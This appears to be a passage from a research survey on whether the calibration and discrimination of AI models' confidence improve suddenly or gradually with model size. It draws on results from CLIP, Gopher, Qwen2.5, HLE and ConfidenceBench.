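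LeVine and colleagues corrected the confidences by fitting one temperature for each model on ImageNet, then using it unchanged on other image collections and with other prompts. This lowered the average ECE of all nine models they tested. The best temperature was about 1.55 for one model and about 1.35 for another, equivalent to lowering the multiplier from 100 to about 65 or 74. Similarities of 0.28 and 0.26 would then give a confidence of 78% or 81% instead of 88%. A single temperature worked about equally well on tests with 10, 100, 397 and 1,000 labels, which is surprising because the number of labels strongly affects the softmax.

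Tu and colleagues found that 40 to 50 labelled images were enough to fit the temperature, and that the images did not have to show the classes the model would be used on. A larger CLIP model might therefore have a much lower ECE before correction only because its temperature was better chosen.

### Size with the training data held fixed

LeVine and colleagues' results include two short series in which the image network grows and the training data stay the same. B, L and H stand for base, large and huge networks. The number after the letter is the width in pixels of the patches the network divides an image into, and smaller patches require more computation. Each value is the ECE in per cent, averaged over three image collections, before and after correction with the temperature fitted on ImageNet.

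| Image network | 400 million pairs | 400 million, corrected | 2 billion pairs | 2 billion, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 4.69 | 3.06 | 3.88 | 2.69 |
| B/16 | 6.34 | 2.22 | 4.65 | 2.96 |
| L/14 | 6.68 | 1.36 | 3.17 | 2.38 |
| H/14 | not tested | not tested | 3.67 | 2.47 |

Calibration does not appear suddenly at a particular size in either series. With 2 billion pairs, the ECE goes up, down and up again within a range of 1.5 percentage points. With 400 million pairs, the uncorrected ECE rises as the network grows, but the corrected ECE falls, so a single constant could evidently correct most of the larger networks' miscalibration. More data also had a bigger effect than any step in size. For the L/14 network, going from 400 million to 2 billion pairs lowered the uncorrected ECE by 3.5 points.

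An apparent jump in ECE can arise when the training data are not held fixed. The two models with an ECE of about 27% both use ResNet-50, an older type of image network. If they are plotted with the other models against the number of training pairs, ECE falls from 27% to about 5% or 6% between 15 million and 400 million pairs, but the type of network and the source of the data change over the same interval. A single temperature brings the two ResNet models down to between 6% and 8%, so most of the apparent fall reflects a badly set constant.

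Results from four networks cannot rule out a brief rise or fall between two neighbouring sizes. But a large, lasting improvement between B/32 and H/14 is unlikely, at least on these three datasets, because it would show in the H/14 results.

Minderer and colleagues covered more sizes, though mostly in classifiers trained on ImageNet, and they reported trends rather than thresholds. After temperature scaling removed general over- or underconfidence, the larger models in nearly every family had slightly higher ECE on ordinary ImageNet photographs. This trend was weak enough that computing ECE with 5,000 bins instead of 15 reversed it among the ResNet-based models they checked. On blurred or distorted photographs, larger models kept their calibration better than small ones did.

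They also varied the amount of pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images. With three increasing amounts of data, one network's ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, and a larger network's was 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236. The type of network had a clearer effect. At any given accuracy, transformers (the type used for the four networks in the table) were better calibrated than the ResNet-based models, and changing the size of the ResNet-based models did not close the gap. This fits the view that design and training matter more than size, although the experiment on pretraining data did not include CLIP.

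Discrimination has received much less attention in this work. The closest thing to a test comes from Minderer and colleagues, who let a classifier decline to answer when its confidence was low, with one penalty for declining and a larger one for errors. They compared two ResNet-based models, a large one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and a small one with an ECE 0.9 points lower. The large model had a lower overall penalty at every penalty ratio they tried, as long as it declined no more than 70% of the images. This result depends on both accuracy and how well confidence separates errors from correct answers, so a model could do better just by making fewer errors.

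### Toxicity classification in Gopher

For text, Wei and colleagues' table lists toxicity classification as improving suddenly at 7.1 billion parameters. The measurements come from *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on the Gopher models, which range from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. All were trained on the same data for the same number of tokens, so they differ mainly in size.

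The DeepMind researchers showed each model an online comment and asked whether it was rude, hateful or otherwise unreasonable. They took the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word and rescaled them to add up to one. They also put labelled examples in the prompt, half of them toxic, so this was few-shot classification, not zero-shot. On 10,000 new comments, the largest model reached an AUROC of about 0.76 with twenty examples. The smaller models did about as well as a random classifier, or worse.

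Wei and colleagues may have placed the threshold at 7.1 billion parameters because the plotted curve rises there, but the original researchers contrast the 280-billion-parameter model with all the smaller ones. If the real improvement came only with the largest model, it happened somewhere between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. No model was tested within that 39-fold gap, so the results can't show whether the change was abrupt.

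The AUROC in this test also measures something different from the discrimination of confidence. It is the chance that a toxic comment gets a higher probability of "yes" than a harmless one, whereas discrimination compares the model's confidence in its right answers with its confidence in its wrong ones. Suppose a model gives "yes" probabilities of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.40 to three toxic comments and 0.35 to a harmless one. Every toxic comment ranks above the harmless one, so the AUROC for toxicity is 1. With a cutoff of 0.5, however, the model classifies the third comment as harmless, and its confidence in this wrong answer is 0.60. Its confidence in its three right answers is 0.52, 0.51 and 0.65. Only one of these is higher than 0.60, so the AUROC for confidence is 0.33. Gopher's result shows that the largest model could recognise toxicity from a prompt, but not whether its confidence was lower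 when it was wrong.

Poor results from a prompt do not prove that a small model lacks the capacity for the task, either. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.924 for a Gopher model with 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to detect offensive remarks in conversations. The data differ from the online comments, and the classifier had learned that remarks at certain positions in a conversation were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive, which may have raised its score. Fine-tuning also teaches a model new things. Still, 1.4 billion parameters were enough to discriminate well between offensive and inoffensive text, so the weak few-shot scores probably arise because small models have difficulty picking up the task from a prompt.

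In another Gopher test, which comes closer to measuring self-knowledge, DeepMind researchers had the models label factual claims as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information" without seeing any evidence. Larger models were better at telling supported claims from refuted ones, and the largest reached 78%. The models' ability to tell refuted claims from those labelled "not enough information" stopped improving after about 1 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* interprets this as a failure to recognise missing knowledge. The test is imperfect because its labels depend on what annotators found in Wikipedia, not on what Gopher had learned. Still, the results give no sign that the ability to recognise missing knowledge appears suddenly at any size up to 280 billion parameters.

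### Learning to link letters to options

Researchers often have language models answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. A model then needs to work out which option is right and which letter stands for it. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call linking letters to options "symbol binding". GPT-3 often failed at this. On one question, it gave "A" the highest probability when "A" stood for pizza, and again when the researchers reordered the options so that "A" stood for French beans.

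To measure symbol binding, Robinson and colleagues presented each question with its options in every possible order, which makes 24 orders for four options. They scored each model by the share of orders in which it chose its most frequent answer. A model that always picks the letter "A" scores 25%, and one that chooses the same answer in every order scores 100%, even if that answer is wrong. On 100 science questions, GPT-2 and a smaller version of InstructGPT scored close to 25%. The largest InstructGPT and Codex, a model for writing code, were highly consistent, and GPT-3 scored about half as high.

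Robinson and colleagues suggest that size may matter, because the large InstructGPT did much better than the small one. But Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, did worse than the slightly smaller GPT-3, so size was not enough. InstructGPT and Codex both started from GPT-3's weights, so their advantage over GPT-3 came from further training. The next table shows accuracy on all 500 science questions. For the column without letters, the researchers scored the text of each option separately in three ways, and the table gives the best result.

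| Model | Accuracy without letters | Accuracy with letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4% | 41.4% |
| InstructGPT | 58.4% | 77.4% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 83.0% |

Between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, accuracy rises by 36 points in the lettered format but by only 1 point without letters. Someone who tested only the lettered format would conclude that the model had learned a lot of science.

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) isolated symbol binding with a test that requires no knowledge. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and offers four colours with letters. All the models they tested could write the right colour without the letters, so any mistake with letters came from the format. They ran the test on versions of Olmo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training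 steps, accuracy rose from nearly random to nearly 100%.

This is a sharp change over training, at a fixed model size, and it has two stages. By 100,000 steps, Olmo usually gave the right letter the highest probability, but by a small margin. The margins were still small at 200,000 steps, and only much longer training widened them until the model gave nearly all the probability to one letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues did not compute ECE or AUROC, but an invented example shows how such a sequence could affect both.

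Suppose a model's judgement of the content of the answer options is perfectly calibrated and never changes. On half the questions it gives its top option a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. On the other half it gives its top option 0.4 and is right 40% of the time. Before the model can link letters to options, it answers "A" to every question with a confidence of 0.40. When it first makes the link, the margins between letters are so small that its confidence is 0.30 on the easier half and 0.27 on the harder half. Later, its letter probabilities match its option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4.

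| Stage | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters not linked to options | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Linked, with small margins | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Linked, with full margins | 0.65 | 0 | 0.77 |

Accuracy and AUROC jump together when linking occurs. ECE first gets worse, because accuracy now far exceeds the model's confidence, and then falls to zero as the margins widen. If one model in a size series came before both changes and the next came after them, all three measures would improve in a single step, and reliable confidence would appear to emerge suddenly.

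Such a jump would be real in the model's output, since sorting answers by the probability of the chosen letter would give a user nothing useful before it and a good ranking afterwards. But the model would have gained no new self-knowledge, because its judgement of the content already contained the information that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Linking may also explain part of the threshold that Du and colleagues found on two lettered exams, though not the one they found on mathematics problems.

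Gopher's results suggest that a model's ability to link letters to answer options can depend on size as well as training. On RACE, a reading test for school pupils, the smaller models were more accurate when the prompt left out the list of options and the researchers scored each option's text. The largest model was more accurate with the list. On TruthfulQA, accuracy without the options in the prompt rose only from 21.5% at 7.1 billion parameters to 25.3% at 280 billion. With lettered options and ten worked examples, it rose from 22.9% to 43.7%. The worked examples probably helped in other ways, so symbol binding may not explain the whole difference. Much smaller models can now link letters to options, since Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters did well enough on lettered questions for Wiegreffe and colleagues to include it in their detailed analysis.

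### Gaps in the size series

For CLIP, the evidence favours gradual or irregular changes in calibration once the training data are fixed, but there is very little evidence about discrimination. A better test could use models like those in a recent scaling study. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) measured CLIP and a related design at many sizes, from a small network (S/32) up to H/14, trained on each of two fixed collections of 1.4 billion image–text pairs. The amount of training ranged from 1.28 million to 3 billion examples. The study fitted smooth curves to performance on tasks such as zero-shot classification and image retrieval. Computing ECE and AUROC for the predictions of a series like this would show whether calibration and discrimination follow equally smooth curves. It would also cover models much weaker than the B/32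 network with which LeVine and colleagues' series begin. A rise in discrimination from chance, if there is one, would most likely appear among those weak models.

For text, the interesting change occurs across the largest gap in model size. Each Gopher model up to 7.1 billion parameters is about 3 to 5 times as large as the one before it, but the next is 39 times as large. The saved versions of Olmo are close together in training, but all have the same size. The Olmo result is still the best evidence of an abrupt change in any of these classifiers, and the change was in the model's ability to use the answer format.

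## Does stated confidence improve, or only accuracy?

A model's confidence can suddenly look reliable when the model learns an answer format or gives better answers. When a model states its confidence as a number, its calibration improves whenever its accuracy rises towards that number, even if the number never changes and the model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### A model that always says 90%

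Take a model that writes "90%" after every answer and is right with frequency $a$. Its scores are

$$\mathrm{ECE} = |0.9 - a|, \qquad \mathrm{AUROC} = 0.5, \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = 0.81 - 0.8a$$

If a model states 0.9 confidence on every answer and its accuracy jumps from 0.30 to 0.80 between two sizes, the ECE falls from 0.60 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.57 to 0.17, while the AUROC stays at chance. As long as accuracy remains below 0.9, any jump in accuracy lowers the ECE by the same amount. Above 0.9, the ECE rises again because the model has become underconfident.

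In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to reason step by step through school mathematics problems and state its confidence. It got 93.6% right and gave 100% confidence every time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.064, but its stated confidence could not be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Eleven small models

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) is the most useful test of this mechanism across model sizes. Shen ran eleven instruction-tuned models from three families, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on a laptop. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (a school science test) and TruthfulQA, giving 25,168 predictions. A single prompt asked for a letter and a whole-number confidence, with no reasoning first. Shen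 used 200 questions from each test to fit corrections and measured results on the rest.

Before using the TruthfulQA data, Shen shuffled the answer options because the correct one came first in all 817 questions. Without shuffling, a model that always chose "A" would have scored 100%, and it would have looked well calibrated if it had also always stated 90% confidence. After shuffling, always choosing "A" scored 24.8%.

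The table shows the Qwen2.5 family, the longest size series in the study. The fifth column gives the ECE each model would have if its stated confidence were always 90%.

| Test | Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always 90% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.563 | 0.522 |
| ARC | 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.235 | 0.492 |
| ARC | 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.150 | 0.554 |
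| ARC | 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.579 |
| ARC | 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.655 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.5 billion | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.676 | 0.477 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.5 billion | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.471 | 0.495 |
| TruthfulQA | 3 billion | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.310 | 0.537 |
| TruthfulQA | 7 billion | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.208 | 0.581 |
| TruthfulQA | 14 billion | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.115 | 0.629 |

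The constant-confidence model comes within 0.08 of the measured ECE in every row because, as Shen reports, median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy had risen towards the level of confidence that small models already expressed.

On TruthfulQA, ECE fell by 0.502 between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, while accuracy rose by 0.561. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence (accuracy plus ECE) rose from 0.855 to 0.914. In that case, the fall in ECE came entirely from higher accuracy, and the rise in confidence offset a small part of it.

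Stated confidence does vary somewhat with model size, though. On ARC, ECE got slightly worse between 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, although accuracy rose by 8.5 points. On the same assumption, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to 0.98, then fell to 0.92 at 7 billion. The drop in ECE from 0.229 to 0.043 between 3 billion and 7 billion looks large partly because the 3-billion-parameter model's stated confidence was unusually high.

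Discrimination improved slowly in Qwen2.5. The AUROC rose by 0.13 on ARC and 0.15 on TruthfulQA over a 28-fold range of sizes, with no step larger than 0.08. These gains are uncertain, since the largest model made only about 100 errors on the ARC questions. The Llama models showed almost no gain, with AUROCs between 0.468 and 0.538 at every size. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model reached an AUROC of 0.640 on TruthfulQA but only 0.509 on ARC, where it answered 89.2% of questions correctly.

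Shen also reworded the prompt for three models on TruthfulQA and reports that every qualitative finding held. The overconfidence did persist, but the differences in AUROC were less stable. In the main experiment, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.489 and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion had 0.629. With the new wording, all three models fell between 0.54 and 0.58, so the gap between those two shrank from 0.14 to at most 0.04. Changing the style of prompt may matter more than rewording it. Tao and colleagues asked for a short analysis first and measured AUROCs of about 0.7 in Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more.

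### When no temperature is high enough

Shen derives a threshold that seems at first to be a sudden change in calibration. A stated percentage has no logits for temperature scaling to divide, so Shen converts the confidence $c$ to log-odds, divides by the temperature $T$ and converts back, which gives

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-c}{c}\right)^{1/T}}$$

A stated confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75 at a temperature of 2, 0.555 at 10 and 0.505 at 100. It never reaches one half. The same holds for any confidence above one half, because $(1-c)/c$ is then less than 1 and stays so when raised to a positive power. If all of a model's confidences exceed one half and its accuracy is below one half, the corrected average must still exceed the accuracy, and so

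$$\mathrm{ECE} \ge \overline{\hat{c}} - a > \tfrac{1}{2} - a$$

No temperature can calibrate such a model. The smallest Qwen2.5 model was right 22.4% of the time on TruthfulQA, so its ECE could not fall below 0.276, and it was 0.283 at the best temperature. In 8 of the 22 combinations of model and test, the search for the best temperature reached its upper limit of 100. Shen reports that the remaining error in all eight was within one percentage point of the theoretical minimum. The published values are consistent with this for five of them, but the other three are 1.5 to 3 points above the minimum.

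A plot of the best temperature against model size could look like a phase transition. Calibrating the model that always says "90%" requires a temperature of 1.6 if its accuracy is 80%, 5.4 if it is 60% and 55 if it is 51%. If its accuracy is below 50%, no temperature works. Qwen2.5 crosses 50% accuracy between 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on ARC, and between 1.5 billion and 3 billion on TruthfulQA.

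However, the change is abrupt only in whether temperature scaling can work. The minimum error, $\tfrac{1}{2} - a$, shrinks steadily to zero as accuracy approaches one half. The threshold also disappears with Platt scaling, a slightly more flexible correction that multiplies the log-odds by one fitted constant and adds another. This lets it lower confidence below one half. It cut the smallest Qwen2.5 model's ECE from 0.497 to 0.022 on ARC and from 0.631 to 0.060 on TruthfulQA. Even a very weak model can therefore have well-calibrated confidence if the correction is fitted to how often the model is right. Its AUROC does not change, because every Platt correction in the study was strictly increasing.

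### When a model may answer alone

Shen's other threshold concerns deferral, where a system answers if its confidence reaches a cutoff and otherwise passes the question to a person. Shen wanted a guarantee that the error rate among the answered questions would stay within a budget. For each possible cutoff, the procedure counts the answered questions $n$ among the 200 set aside, and the errors $k$ among them. It then finds the error rate $r$ that solves

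$$\Pr\bigl[\mathrm{Binomial}(n, r) \le k\bigr] = \frac{0.05}{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of cutoffs under consideration. This $r$ is an upper limit on the true error rate, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. Dividing by $m$ allows for the fact that trying many cutoffs gives chance more opportunities to make one look safe. The system uses the lowest cutoff whose upper limit is within the budget, and if there is none, it defers every question. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence as long as later questions come from the same distribution.

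With an error limit of 20%, the procedure did not allow any Qwen2.5 model up to 3 billion parameters to answer ARC questions alone. It allowed the 7 billion parameter model to answer 93.3% of them and the 14 billion parameter model 99.8%. The main change between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters was in the overall error rate, which fell from 25.0% to 12.1%, below the limit. AUROC rose only from 0.554 to 0.579.

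A model with constant confidence would behave in almost the same way. Every cutoff would keep either all of its answers or none, so the share it may answer alone would be either 0% or 100%. With 20 possible cutoffs, close to the average number of distinct confidence levels in Shen's results, the share would be 100% if the model made no more than about 24 errors on the 200 questions. We would therefore expect a jump like the one to 93.3% from a model whose confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right.

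Only one success clearly relied on discrimination. The 14-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 21.5% on TruthfulQA, above the budget. When the procedure limited it to the 43.6% of questions on which it was most confident, its error rate fell to 14.2%.

These changes are abrupt in that models cross a usability threshold, whose position depends on the rule. With a 10% budget, a model that always states the same confidence may make only about 8 errors on the 200 calibration questions, and no model in the study passed. The largest Qwen2.5 model might pass with far more calibration questions, since its error rate on ARC was 8.2%. With a 20% budget, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 failed and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 passed, although Gemma 3 was more accurate on the ARC test questions. Near the pass mark, a few extra errors on the calibration questions can decide the result.

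The threshold also differs between tasks. When Shen applied the 7-billion-parameter model's ARC threshold to TruthfulQA, the model answered 99.8% of the questions and got 30.8% wrong. Both tests are multiple-choice. Shen used quantised models, which store their parameters at lower precision, and this can itself affect confidence.

### Vision–language models and quantisation

*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) shows the effect of quantisation on Qwen2-VL, an open family of models that answer questions about images. The models chose among four names for the dish in each of 100 food photographs. Ferdous showed them the original photographs and versions with six kinds of damage, such as blur or poor light, each at three levels of severity. The table gives averages over these 19 conditions.

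| | 2 billion, full precision | 2 billion, 4-bit | 7 billion, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Responses with a usable stated confidence | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, token probability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Ferdous compares the two 4-bit models and concludes that size greatly improves token probability as a way to detect errors, but improves stated confidence much less. Most of the apparent gain in token probability comes from the damage that 4-bit quantisation did to the smaller model. At full precision, the smaller model already had an AUROC of 0.95, so a larger full-precision model could have beaten it by at most 0.05.

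The result for stated confidence is less clear. The small 4-bit model gave a usable number only 64% of the time, so its AUROC covers a selected subset of answers. At full precision, the small model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011 but an AUROC of 0.56. It gave a confidence of about 90% nearly every time and was right about 90% of the time, much like the constant-confidence model. Ferdous acknowledges that testing two sizes cannot locate a threshold.

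Ferdous also calls it a recurring finding that larger language models are better calibrated mainly because they are more accurate, and cites Xiong and colleagues. But Xiong and colleagues make that argument about step-by-step prompting, which raised accuracy while stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100%. They report that more capable models improve in both calibration and discrimination. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, average ECE over eight tests fell from 0.520 to 0.180, and average AUROC rose from 0.513 to 0.627.

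These models are also not versions of one model at different sizes. Vicuna, with 13 billion parameters, had a lower average ECE than GPT-3, with 175 billion. So the evidence that accuracy drives most of the gain with size comes from results like Shen's, not from the paper usually cited for it.

### Correcting the answer key

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) offers an unusual check on the mechanism, because researchers changed models' measured accuracy without changing the models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced 2,500 very hard academic questions and reported low accuracy and poor calibration among the best models of the time. Many of the questions or their reference answers turned out to be wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) revised 1,143 questions and marked another 689 as uncertain.

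They then compared models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. They measured calibration error with a root-mean-square version of the ECE, which gives large gaps more weight. The table shows this error in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 56 | 49 |
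| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 40 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 45 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 55 | 46 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 66 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 56 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 73 | 63 |

Correcting the answer key improved calibration by raising measured accuracy. For every model, calibration error fell by as much as accuracy rose, to within 1.5 points. Average stated confidence on the full set hardly changed, although it rose by about 2 to 11 points on questions whose wording had been faulty.

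One model can be much better calibrated than another with similar accuracy. On the original questions, Gemini 3 Pro was slightly more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6, but its calibration error was 16 points higher. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, accuracy rose by 9 points and calibration error fell by 15, so the newer model probably also stated lower confidence. In August 2025, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard already included one model with 21.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 72, and another with 20.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 34.

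The way contributors chose the questions makes trends over time hard to interpret. According to Scale AI, a question qualified only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. This lowered those models' accuracy by design, which made them look more overconfident. Later models could have lower calibration errors partly because the questions weren't chosen based on their failures.

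A low calibration error on HLE would not show that a model discriminates well or that it rarely invents answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error. The leaderboard does not report AUROC, which would measure discrimination.

### Signs of discrimination in frontier models

The best evidence that some frontier models have improved in their stated confidence, and not only in accuracy, comes from *ConfidenceBench* by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026). They wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions in four equal groups: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. They tested 15 model configurations three times each, including three of GPT-5 with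 different amounts of reasoning.

The study reports Brier scores and ECE but not AUROC, though its Brier scores can still show discrimination. A model with accuracy $a$ that gives the same confidence to every answer can score no lower than $a(1-a)$, the uncertainty term of the Brier score. A lower score therefore proves that the model was more confident, on average, in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

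| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Best Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.705 | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
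| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Four of these models were right between 69% and 71% of the time, but their Brier scores ranged from 0.133 to 0.213, so accuracy cannot explain the range. Claude Opus 4.6 had a much better (lower) Brier score than it would have had by stating the best single confidence for every question, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than that. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right 70.5% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.105.

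However, the test makes discrimination easier than most exams do. A model can do well by recognising which kind of question it faces, since the calculations are easy for most of the models and the colour of the kiosk is impossible to work out. The prompt also tells models that 25 means a random guess. The figures for GPT-5 Nano cover only 488 of its 600 responses, because it refused many of the questions about books.

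ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the larger model in a generation consistently has the lower Brier score. Their results mostly fit this, but GPT-5 Mini and Nano both scored better than the full GPT-5 model did with little reasoning. Part of the advantage of larger models also comes from accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.042, and about three quarters of that is the difference between their best constant-confidence scores. Nor was every new model better, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models.

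Later results suggest that discrimination has improved too, though unevenly. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared models from June and July 2026. Llama 4 Maverick, in the June group, stated an average confidence of 87.5% but was right 58.3% of the time, while the average confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol, in the July group, was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. The largest gap that any model showed between its average confidence on right and wrong answers also grew, from 7.8 points in June to 12.4 in July. This suggests better discrimination, which a rise in accuracy alone would not produce.

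Discrimination can also outpace calibration. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra about its chances of resolving 100 mathematical conjectures. The model greatly overestimated its chances but still ranked the conjectures well enough to help choose which to attempt. Overconfidence remains common elsewhere. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six developers and found that 72% of wrong answers came with a stated confidence above 80.

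None of these frontier results can show at what size discrimination improved, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their models' parameter counts.

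## Is there a size below which confidence carries no information?

If discrimination emerged suddenly, AUROC would be about 0.5 in every model below some size. In the smallest Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, the AUROC of stated confidence was indeed between 0.48 and 0.53. It is less clear whether AUROC is also near 0.5 in larger models, or for signals other than stated confidence.

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) provides the best evidence for a floor in larger models. Cacioli tested seven open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 TriviaQA questions, asking each model to answer and then state its confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95 or higher, ranging from 72.4% to 96.8% across models. Cacioli had preregistered the predictions that this average would exceed 60% and that at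 least four models would fail a screen for usable confidence, and all seven failed it.

### A screen that looks for confidence below 50

The screen is based on a check used with personality questionnaires, where psychologists look for people who answered "true" to everything before interpreting any scores. It counts a stated confidence of 50 or more as high and anything less as low, then applies four checks.

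| Check | A model fails if |
|---|---|
| Variety | it states fewer than three different values, or over 95% of its answers fall on one side of 50 |
| Doubt about right answers | at least 50% of its right answers have low confidence |
| Confidence in wrong answers | at least 95% of its wrong answers have high confidence |
| Direction | low confidence is more common among right answers than wrong ones, by over 5 percentage points |

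The last three checks also require statistical support. The lower end of the confidence interval must be above 40% for doubt about right answers and above 90% for confidence in wrong answers. For direction, the interval must exclude zero.

All seven models failed the check for variety, and two of them never stated a confidence below 50. But a model's confidence can be informative even if it fails this check. A model that stated 95 or 99 after every right answer and 60 after every wrong one would fail, although its AUROC would be 1.

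The AUROC uses the stated numbers themselves, and it ranged from 0.527 to 0.683 in the seven models. A few lower confidences are enough to produce such values. Suppose a model uses only two levels of confidence and gives the lower one to a share $w$ of its wrong answers and a share $c$ of its right ones. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + w - c)$$

If a model is right 70% of the time and states a confidence of 95 on nine answers out of ten, and a lower one on the rest, its AUROC depends on how often the lower-confidence answers are wrong. If all of them are wrong, $w$ is one third, $c$ is zero and the AUROC is 0.667. If they are wrong only as often as the others, the AUROC is 0.5.

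Cacioli argues that a system cannot act on a signal that is identical for 97% of its inputs. In the example, however, a reviewer who checked only the tenth of answers marked doubtful would find a third of the errors.

### Moving the dividing line

Whether a model passes the screen depends largely on the choice of 50 as the line between low and high confidence. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) revised the screen and applied it to stated confidence from three larger datasets. Most models failed with the line at 50, and most passed with it at 90 or 95. One dataset included models ranging from Gemma 3 1B to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so failing at 50 does not seem limited to small models. An earlier draft of the paper split each model's confidence values at their median instead. Of 33 models, 31 passed when values equal to the median counted as high, but 28 failed when those values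 counted as low.

The revision also weakens the case for the original screen. The saturation study had cited a comparison in which models that failed the screen had an average AUROC of 0.357, compared with 0.624 for models that passed. Cacioli no longer treats this as validation, because the comparison used the same questions and confidence judgements as the screen.

In the yes-or-no version of the revised screen, twenty models answered 452 two-option questions and then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. A model passed only if it withdrew wrong answers measurably more often than right ones. Gemma 3 1B passed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not, because it kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers.

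This does not show that the smaller model discriminates better. Cacioli calculates that a model must make at least 35 errors before the screen can establish that it keeps nearly all its wrong answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made too few for a firm verdict. Even among the models that passed, the correlation between keeping an answer and being right was at most 0.322. Only 6 of the 20 verdicts were reliably the same when Cacioli used half the questions, and Cacioli had chosen parts of the revised procedure using the same data. Still, a model with 1 billion parameters gave some information about its errors, which is evidence against a general floor between 3 and 9 billion.

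### Why Gemma 3 27B does not locate a threshold

Comparing the seven saturated models with Gemma 3 27B might suggest a threshold between 9 and 27 billion parameters. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B used both ends of the confidence scale, though it favoured the upper end. Its ECE was 0.12 and its AUROC was 0.71 on questions mainly from TriviaQA.

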